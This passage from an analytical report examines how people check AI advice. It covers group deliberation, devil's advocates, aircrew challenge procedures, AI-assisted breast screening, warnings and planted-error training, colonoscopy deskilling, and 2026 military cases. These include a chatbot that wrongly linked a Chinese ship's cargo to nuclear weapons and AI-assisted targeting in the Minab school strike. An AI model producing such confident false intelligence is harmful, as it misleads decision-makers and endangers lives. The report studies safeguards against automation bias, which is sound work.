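
| | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 68.4% |
| Individuals with the chatbot | 69.1% |
| Groups that discussed first | 75.0% |
| Groups that saw the chatbot's answer first | 78.9% |

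Groups were also less likely than individuals to give up a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one. Groups that discussed first relied on the chatbot least, but they also kept more of their own mistakes. These groups had only one minute to consider the chatbot's answer, while the other groups had two minutes to discuss it, so the order may not explain the difference.

In the groups that discussed first in Natali and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's advice removed about twice as many errors as the discussion did. Combining the members' individual answers would have produced 38 errors in total. Discussion reduced this to 32, and the chatbot's advice then reduced it to 19. These results seem to conflict with the paper's conclusion that deliberation with peers is the most powerful way to improve performance. The experiment was also very small. The paper mentions six groups, though its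 statistics imply seven, and no group's advantage over the chatbot alone was statistically significant.

An earlier experiment, by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues in 2023, found that groups followed an AI model more than individuals did when predicting whether defendants would reoffend. This was true whether the model was right or wrong, although groups were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. Many groups opened their discussion with the AI's recommendation, which may have anchored the rest of the discussion.

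The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but a group predicting whether a defendant will reoffend has no such proof, so the AI's recommendation may be the nearest thing it has to an authority. Many serious decisions are closer to that prediction, including whether a blurred shape on a radar screen is a hostile aircraft.

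### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Groups have well-known weaknesses even without a machine. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) note in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that groups dwell on information everyone already has, neglect what only one member knows and agree too early. Members may also keep quiet for fear of being judged. One traditional remedy is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured answer whatever they privately believe.

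A devil's advocate who objects every time provides no information about which answers are wrong. In the earlier X-ray example, an independent reader's objections were correct as often as 1 time in 12, while an advocate who opposed all 1,000 readings would be correct only 1 time in 100. The advocate can help only by producing arguments or evidence that make someone check the answer again.

Sincere dissent seems to stimulate better thinking than assigned dissent. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a person who really disagreed with a group with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to agree with the assigned argument, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than all three. Related work by Nemeth and colleagues suggests this is partly because people facing a devil's advocate may focus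 on finding more support for what they already believe.

Those experiments measured the quality of people's thinking, not whether anyone caught a machine's errors, but they suggest a better way to choose a challenger. A hospital can't order a doctor to disagree sincerely, so it could ask several doctors to record their readings before they see the machine's, then let whoever disagrees speak first.

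A language model can also play devil's advocate. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI model's recommendations along with an advocate that ran on a large language model. Versions of the advocate differed in whether they challenged the AI's recommendation or the group's majority view, and in whether they joined the conversation or only stated an objection. Those that challenged the AI's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI more appropriately, and people usually didn't feel they were working much harder with an advocate present.

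An AI devil's advocate has no career to protect, so it can raise objections that a junior employee might not. But it may make the same errors as the AI adviser. If a hospital used one language model to recommend a treatment and a copy of it to argue the other side, both could overlook the same drug interaction. Another concern is that the dissenting AIs in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment made people more willing to reject the majority's answer whether it was right or wrong.

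### How aircrews escalate a challenge

In January 1982, ice blocked sensors on an Air Florida Boeing 737 taking off from Washington, so the instruments overstated the engines' thrust. The first officer said several times that the readings didn't look right, but he never demanded that the captain stop. The captain disagreed with him and continued the take-off. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died.

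Airlines now train crews for this situation as part of crew resource management (CRM). According to Shively, Lachter and colleagues, airlines developed CRM to ensure that pilots draw on their teammates' opinions and abilities, after investigators blamed crews for several accidents. Other industries, most notably medicine, have since adopted it.

One method taught to pilots has four steps, with the initials PACE:

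1. Probe: ask a question, such as "Does that thrust reading look right to you?"
2. Alert: state the problem, for example that the reading doesn't match the other engine instruments.
3. Challenge: say that the present plan is unsafe and propose another, such as abandoning the take-off.
4. Emergency: give an unmistakable warning that the danger is immediate.

Some crews also learn a two-challenge rule. If the pilot flying doesn't respond adequately to two challenges, the other pilot takes control. The rule means the challenger doesn't have to decide in a few seconds whether the situation justifies defying a superior.

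The evidence that CRM training changes how crews behave is stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of such training. They found that trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but they could not establish an effect on safety. Accidents are so rare that few airlines could detect such an effect. The evaluations also cover whole programmes, so they don't show how much the escalation steps contribute. And the steps help only after somebody has noticed a problem, which Skitka's pairs often failed to do.

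### Breast screening with fewer second readings

Breast-cancer screening gives researchers a rare chance to see what happens when an organisation removes human checks. Even before AI, the benefit of two radiologists reading every mammogram was uncertain. Cymek cites some studies that found slightly more cancers with two readers, others that found no difference, and one in which extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

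MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the program marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

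The trial's main results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, include interval cancers, diagnosed between a clear screening result and the date the next screening is due. These partly measure what screening missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
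| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found more cancers. The true effect on interval cancers could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. Even that rise would be within the limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the new method no worse.

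This is strong evidence against keeping a second human reader for every mammogram on principle. It is especially striking because the trial removed the second reader from cases the program rated low risk. If the program gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist was left to catch it, and that radiologist could see the score. This should have made the arrangement vulnerable to automation bias, yet interval cancers did not clearly increase.

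But MASAI doesn't show that screening can do without people. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial never tested the program alone. It also removed second readings at the same time as it gave the remaining readers the program's scores and marks. Losing the second readers may have caused some cancers to be missed, even if the program's help more than made up for that loss. And screening lasted less than two years, which may be too short for complacency or a loss of skill to show.

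### Making a second check worth having

Individual accountability is the best-supported way to improve a second check. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, adding a second person to monitor helped only when people expected personal feedback. An employer could reproduce this by planting known errors and privately telling each reviewer how many they caught. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts for years.

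The evidence for hiding the first answer is more mixed. It prevented loafing among people with several tasks but made little difference to those with only one. Hiding one human reviewer's answer from another has little downside, but hiding the machine's answer deprives reviewers of its help. Radiologists in MASAI saw the program's scores and marks and still did well, which is a reason to reserve hiding the machine's answer for decisions where a missed machine error would be especially harmful.

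Giving each reviewer different evidence has the strongest theoretical case but has had almost no direct tests. The second reviewer may catch an error that the first could not have found, however carefully they looked. In Skitka's study, pilots and co-pilots watched the same screen, and in Cymek's, inspectors searched the same images. A hospital could instead give one doctor the scan and another the patient's symptoms and history. An intelligence unit could have one officer read the AI's summary and another read the original documents.

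A reviewer's objection also needs an answer. The organisation should decide in advance who must respond, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. For a disputed scan, the rule might be that a senior radiologist gives written reasons within a day and the patient's case stays open until then. Few experiments have tested such rules with AI systems, but without a rule, the person in charge may hear a correct objection and not act on it, as happened with the first officer's remarks before the Potomac crash.

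## Training people to catch errors and keeping their skill

A reviewer with the time and standing to object still has to notice that the machine is wrong. Training could help a doctor who checks an X-ray program in four ways:

- The doctor learns that the program errs, for example that it misreads 1 X-ray in 100.
- The doctor learns where it errs, for example that it often misses fractures near the growing ends of children's bones.
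- The doctor gets into the habit of examining each X-ray before accepting the program's reading.
- The doctor keeps the skill to read X-rays without the program.

A doctor who checks every X-ray but can no longer recognise a faint fracture will still approve the machine's report when it misses one. A course can therefore improve either people's checking habits or their diagnostic skill without helping them catch more errors.

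### Warnings

The simplest form of training is a one-sentence warning on the screen before work starts. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI system labelled the first 60 samples and mislabelled ten of them, all with the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then judged 25 samples without the AI.

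In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, some people read a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third also had a group that read the warning but got no help from the AI. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

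| | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** no information | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| **Experiment 2:** no warning | 30% | 28% |
| General warning | 17% | 14% |
| **Experiment 3:** no warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
| General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The second column shows that people kept making the AI's mistake even after the AI was gone. A reviewer who adopts a machine's errors is no longer an independent check, even when working alone.

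Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy. The evidence for this is weak because the "80% correct" group fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. The general warning worked in the second experiment but hardly helped in the third while the AI was on. Both experiments used the same wording, so it makes sense to combine them. Weighted by group size, the figures are about 24% for warned participants and 32% for unwarned ones with the AI on, and about 14% and 26% after it was switched off. The warning therefore probably helped somewhat, but warned people with the AI still made far more of these errors than people who had never used it.

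Students who received no information about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice more than any other group in that experiment, even though they knew it made mistakes. They estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. Their main problem was failing to act on that knowledge in the ten cases where its advice was wrong.

The warnings didn't make people noticeably worse on the samples the AI got right, but the task was so easy that people could find most of the right answers on their own. On a harder task, a warning could lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. Other warnings have failed altogether. Vicente and Matute describe a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which people kept following an AI's wrong recommendations after learning about its limitations and likely sources of error.

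Participants in the three experiments did not learn which samples the AI got wrong. Telling them in one sentence that the AI misjudged samples with a narrow majority of one colour would have let them ignore its advice on those samples and use it on the rest.

### A 20-hour course for physicians

A trial in Pakistan shows that doctors remain vulnerable to errors in machine advice even after training, though a longer course could teach people more than a warning does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, describes the trial. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half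 of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the whole difference came from the other three, where the errors lowered the share of correct diagnoses by about 37 percentage points. The advice did this harm even though it was optional. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

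The trial can't show whether the course helped, because all the physicians took it. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. To find out, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to physicians who had taken the course and to others still waiting for it.

### Showing where the machine may be wrong

In a later trial by the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training again diagnosed six cases, three of them with deliberately wrong advice. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

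This is some evidence that people catch more errors when they know where to look. The score covered all six cases, so the gain remained even after counting any good advice that the lights led physicians to reject. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the lights from the effect of the overall accuracy figure.

The lights may also have worked better than they would in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. But the experiments on correlated errors found that when a language model makes its own mistake, other models often make it too. The light would then be green for the errors that people most need to catch.

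A course could teach the same kind of knowledge by going through a system's past failures. The course would need repeating after each update, because the new version might fail on different cases. If it did, a doctor who relied on the old version's weak points would check the wrong X-rays.

### Meeting failures in training

People may take a machine's fallibility more seriously after they have seen it make mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. All knew the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's advice, although their checks were still incomplete.

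It is less clear whether they caught more errors. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had generally checked less than those who rejected it, which suggests that more checking should help. But the experiment had only 12 people in each group and very few wrong diagnoses, too few to establish that the training itself prevented errors.

The kind of failure people experience in training also matters. In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The aid was fully reliable for some participants, gave wrong diagnoses to others and failed to report faults to the rest. A week later, everyone worked with an aid that made both kinds of error. Those whose training aid had failed to report faults were especially likely to follow the new aid's wrong diagnoses. They may have learned to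 look for unreported faults while still trusting the diagnoses they received.

Training on errors of omission could therefore leave people prone to errors of commission. A radiologist who has practised finding tumours that a program left unmarked hasn't necessarily practised rejecting its marks on healthy tissue.

A few early failures may not be enough either. They made little difference in the emissions study, but workers there learned that the values were wrong only if they noticed for themselves. In training, a trainer can point out each error as soon as the trainee misses it.

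### Planted errors at airports

Airports continue this kind of training during ordinary work. Threat image projection, a feature of the X-ray machines that screen baggage, occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag. The machine then displays a message that the threat was fictitious, whether the screener reported it or missed it.

Planting images of threats gives screeners more threats to find and immediate feedback on each one. It also gives the airport a record of how many they miss, which real bombs could hardly provide. The airport can't easily tell how much the planted images improve detection of real threats, because real threats are so rare and there is usually no comparison group of screeners working without the images.

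Laboratory experiments provide better evidence on the principle. In one experiment on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave volunteers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and feedback was complete. The volunteers then remained more willing to report targets when targets were rare and they got no feedback. Such practice counteracts people's reluctance to report rare targets, but it also produces more false alarms, so an organisation needs an easy way to resolve them.

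A hospital could do something similar with a program that reads X-rays. Suppose the program misreads 10 X-rays in 1,000, and the hospital replaces 40 of its correct readings with wrong ones. The reviewer then sees an average of one error in every 20 X-rays instead of one in every 100. If the reviewer catches 30 of the 40 planted errors, the hospital can estimate that the reviewer catches about 75% of errors like those, with a plausible range of roughly 60% to 86%.

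A test with planted errors measures only how well people catch errors of the same kind. Workers in the emissions study caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of errors that required specialist knowledge. If their employer had planted only mistyped numbers, it would have concluded that they caught about four errors in five. If the system's real errors were an equal mixture of the two kinds, the true figure would have been about 57%. Staff who received feedback only on mistyped numbers could also learn to look for those and neglect other errors.

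Airport screeners face a version of this problem because some of the threat images planted in their X-ray scans look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that about a third of a sample of these images had visual flaws or showed unrealistic situations. A screener who learns to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding a real bomb. The collection of images is also limited, so screeners may come to recognise particular ones.

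An organisation can reduce the risk by planting mistakes the system has actually made and replacing them often, but it can plant only mistakes that somebody has already found. If a program and its reviewers have always missed the same kind of fracture, the planted cases will never include it. The organisation must also ensure that nobody acts on a planted error. Airport software can remove a fake image of a knife at once, but a false diagnosis could end up in a patient's records.

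### Colonoscopies in Poland

Warnings and planted errors do not help a reviewer who can no longer judge a case alone. The best-known evidence that AI can cause this loss of skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box around suspicious areas on the video. The doctor still has to find any growth the system leaves unmarked, so the doctor's unaided skill protects the patient from errors of omission.

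Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those examined without it afterwards, a difference of 60 patients in every 1,000, with a plausible range of 16 to 105.

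Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the system become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors' habit of searching changed as well as their skill. Three months is a short time for people with decades of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping.

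### Objections to the Polish study

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The paper itself contains several reasons for caution:

- Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and the new patients may have differed from the old.
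- Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, which is also below the original 28.4%. Detection would fall with and without AI if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas.
- The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average whatever happens.
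- The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Any loss may have involved mostly less dangerous growths.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. These points make the result harder to dismiss, but they can't rule out unrecorded differences between the groups. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call it "hypothesis-generating".

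One of those letters, from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), questions whether a fall in unaided detection has to be harmful. They argue that doctors may practise frame-by-frame searching less because they are giving more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Doctors also need those skills to challenge the AI's advice.

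### Later studies of the same question

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

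| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did clearly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted estimate is precise enough to make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. The results for the other seven are harder to interpret because they were still learning, and well over a year of natural improvement could have hidden some loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

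The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that was giving up its AI system, but not one that used it every day and needed its doctors to notice its mistakes.

Two differences make the Norwegian study a weaker test than its size suggests. It didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to find them. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

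Other studies also found no decline. Pedersen and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced, although the doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors. These results make a large and lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy look less likely than it did in 2025. They provide little evidence about people who work with AI for ten years, or who never learned the job without it.

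### Practice without the machine

Airlines have worried about skill loss for longer than hospitals have. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. Its training rules also require airline pilots to practise certain tasks manually in a simulator, including a departure, an arrival and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. The airspeed exercise resembles challenging machine advice, because the crew has to recognise that an instrument is wrong and keep the aircraft safe without it.

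Pilots' mental skills may need more protection than their hand-flying. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The results suggest that these mental skills last better in pilots who stay involved in the flight while the automation is on.

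A pilot could therefore meet a quota of manual landings without practising detecting a faulty instrument. Similarly, a doctor who examines patients with the AI switched off stays skilled at finding growths but gets no practice at rejecting a convincing false mark from the AI.

van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of routine or simulated work without AI, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI for trainees. The separate records are useful in any case, since a hospital that measures only aided performance can't see its doctors' own skill decline.

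The Polish study gives little support for scheduled periods without AI. After the AI was introduced, doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If the fall in detection was real, this much unaided work didn't prevent it, and if it wasn't real, the study gives no reason to think that doctors need such periods. Practice sessions with feedback might still do more than ordinary unaided work, in which doctors rarely find out what they missed.

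Switching off the AI can also leave polyps undetected. Less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps of 5 mm or more in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and in 31.9% before they used it, a difference of 76 patients in every 1,000. Experienced doctors in the same study did not find measurably fewer without AI. Trainees are therefore better off practising on recorded or simulated cases, where a teacher can also show them what they missed.

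### Which training works, and for how long

Practice on frequent errors with immediate feedback has the best support. Wolfe's short bursts of such practice kept people reporting rare targets. Participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment became much better at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when they received feedback and a bonus. Warnings have a smaller and less reliable effect, but they are so cheap that an organisation may as well use them, provided it doesn't count them as a safeguard. General AI courses remain unproven because the trial in Pakistan had no untrained group.

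Most of these benefits have been shown only within the experiment itself. Vicente and Matute's online participants finished the whole task in about 14 minutes. Sauer and colleagues tested people a week after training, and the differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the three-hour test. Airports repeat their planted images throughout a screener's career, which is sensible given this uncertainty. A hospital that trains its staff once a year would be assuming, without evidence, that the effect lasts for months.

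None of these experiments compared trained people with and without a tight deadline. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far longer than an air-defence crew would get. Since time pressure in the puzzle experiment mainly impaired people's own reasoning, training that makes the right judgment quick and familiar seems more promising than training that only makes people suspicious. To test this, researchers could train one group to recognise a system's typical errors and give another group only a general warning. They could then test both groups with ten seconds per case, on the day of the training and again six months later.

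## Authority and time to stop a decision in military command and law

An intelligence officer may know that a report is wrong and still be unable to reach the commander before the missiles leave. To stop a decision, a challenger needs five things:

- Source evidence, because an officer who sees only the machine's conclusion can't check it against the documents or images behind it.
- Enough time to look at that evidence before the action becomes irreversible.
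- A right to delay, so that the action waits until somebody has answered the objection.
- Protection from blame, since most objections to an accurate machine are mistaken even when they are worth checking. (Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm.)
- A record of objections and answers, without which the organisation can't learn how often its challengers were right.

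### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a doubt arrived just in time. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells it in this order:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot.
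2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The resulting report linked it to a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

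CNN's sources therefore give the AI a much clearer part in the error than Keating's shorter retelling did. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* differs on one step, saying that the analyst, not the chatbot, combined the intercepts with the open sources. If so, the analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against that evidence. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions, so the whole account depends on anonymous sources.

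The report's standard format probably made the error harder to catch. Commanders are used to trusting reports in that format, and they apparently didn't know that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Everyone who read the report was relying on the chatbot's answer, so any agreement among them was not further evidence for the claim.

The check that worked was a closer reading of the intelligence. Nobody has said publicly who asked for it, or whether it was a routine step before boarding a foreign ship or somebody's hunch. Only a routine step could be counted on to happen again. The check also came very late. If the report had noted that a chatbot identified the cargo, and had linked to the manifest, it could have prompted the same check before any aircraft took off.

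One source told CNN that similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence services. Like other near misses, this case can't show how many errors go uncaught. Officials also said that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a source who sees "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

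### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. American officials and news organisations put the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 182. The site had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, but satellite images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. The main American targeting database still listed it as a military facility.

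The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no public evidence establishes that an AI system chose the school as a target. The military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for planning and targeting. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. The officials said the misclassified site was entered into Maven with other possible targets and was among those recommended for the first day. On this account, the mistaken label came from an old military record, and the software kept it.

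There are two accounts of why nobody stopped the strike. CNN's sources said in July that the targeting system carried warnings that some records were years out of date. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary, adds that a target with such a warning needed a senior officer's approval to go on the list. Senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that, according to two sources, the commanders did so for "expediency" and this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

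Officials cited by Bloomberg emphasized the software's role more. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

CNN and Bloomberg describe different failures. In CNN's account, the computer system issued a correct warning and the people with authority overrode it, which is the reverse of the usual worry about human oversight. In Bloomberg's, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one system while some staff relied on another. But more warnings would help only in Bloomberg's version. If commanders can clear a warning with a signature, the better remedy is to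 keep the target off the list until an analyst has updated its record.

American analysts had already noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, and recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Their observation was correct and independent of the old record, but for more than six years it stayed where nobody building the target list would see it.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm could also have checked targets, but the Pentagon had cut their number by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site, and no rule required them to. If a specialist needed half an hour to compare one target with recent images, checking the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day would take at least 500 hours, which is five ten-hour days for a team of ten or fifty for one person.

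The Pentagon has not yet released its own findings. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. By October the main inquiry was nearly complete, according to officials quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, but senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it.

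Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another strike that day. This is the closest thing to a published official finding, but it is not binding. Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate both Minab and the Chinese ship, though Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the senators' material doesn't independently establish either failure.

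The table compares the two cases with the list above, as anonymous sources describe them.

| What a challenger needs | Chinese ship | School in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Source evidence | Available to somebody, but readers apparently didn't know AI had been used | The analysts' note was outside the main database |
| Time | Just enough | Analysts could not update every record before the strikes |
| Right to delay | Officials halted the operation | Senior officers could hold back flagged targets, but approved some |
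| Protection from blame | Not public | Not public |
| Record of objections | Not public | The warnings were on record, but any reasons for overriding them are not public |

### When waiting costs lives

In war, stopping to check a decision can also lead to deaths. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The ship did not fire at the incoming missiles, and 37 sailors died. The next year, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its crew thought the aircraft was a fighter descending to attack them, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it climbing. Waiting and acting can therefore both lead to deaths, and hurried human judgment can fail even when the machine is correct.

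Military planners want AI mainly because it shortens the work before a decision. If a missile launcher can move or fire within ten minutes, a check that takes an hour has the same effect as deciding not to strike. American officials also worry that a slower military would fall behind China's.

This argument is much weaker for a building that has stood for a decade. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguishes planned targets from those that forces find during combat. "A rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing," she told Bloomberg, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts under pressure before the Iran war made a similar distinction, updating mobile and more threatening targets first and leaving fixed sites such as the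 school largely unverified. That order was sensible, but it doesn't explain why the unverified sites had to stay on the first day's list.

Planners would reply that surprise matters for fixed targets too, because a base that survives the first day might be used to launch an attack the next day. They hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond, and the Revolutionary Guards' naval sites were high-priority targets.

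Suppose 1 in 100 outdated records describes a civilian site, a strike on such a site kills 100 people, and a one-day check finds four out of five of these errors. Checking one target saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 lives on average, so the delay is worthwhile unless it leads to more than 0.8 deaths per postponed strike on average. Delaying a strike on a launcher aimed at an occupied barracks could easily lead to more deaths than that, but delaying one on a storage depot probably wouldn't. The commander can also postpone only the strikes on targets that carry a warning and carry out the rest on schedule.

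Striking faster also doesn't necessarily win a war. American forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes the war as still inconclusive nearly nine months after it began. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". That doesn't show that slower targeting would have achieved more, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that speed helps before giving up a check to gain it.

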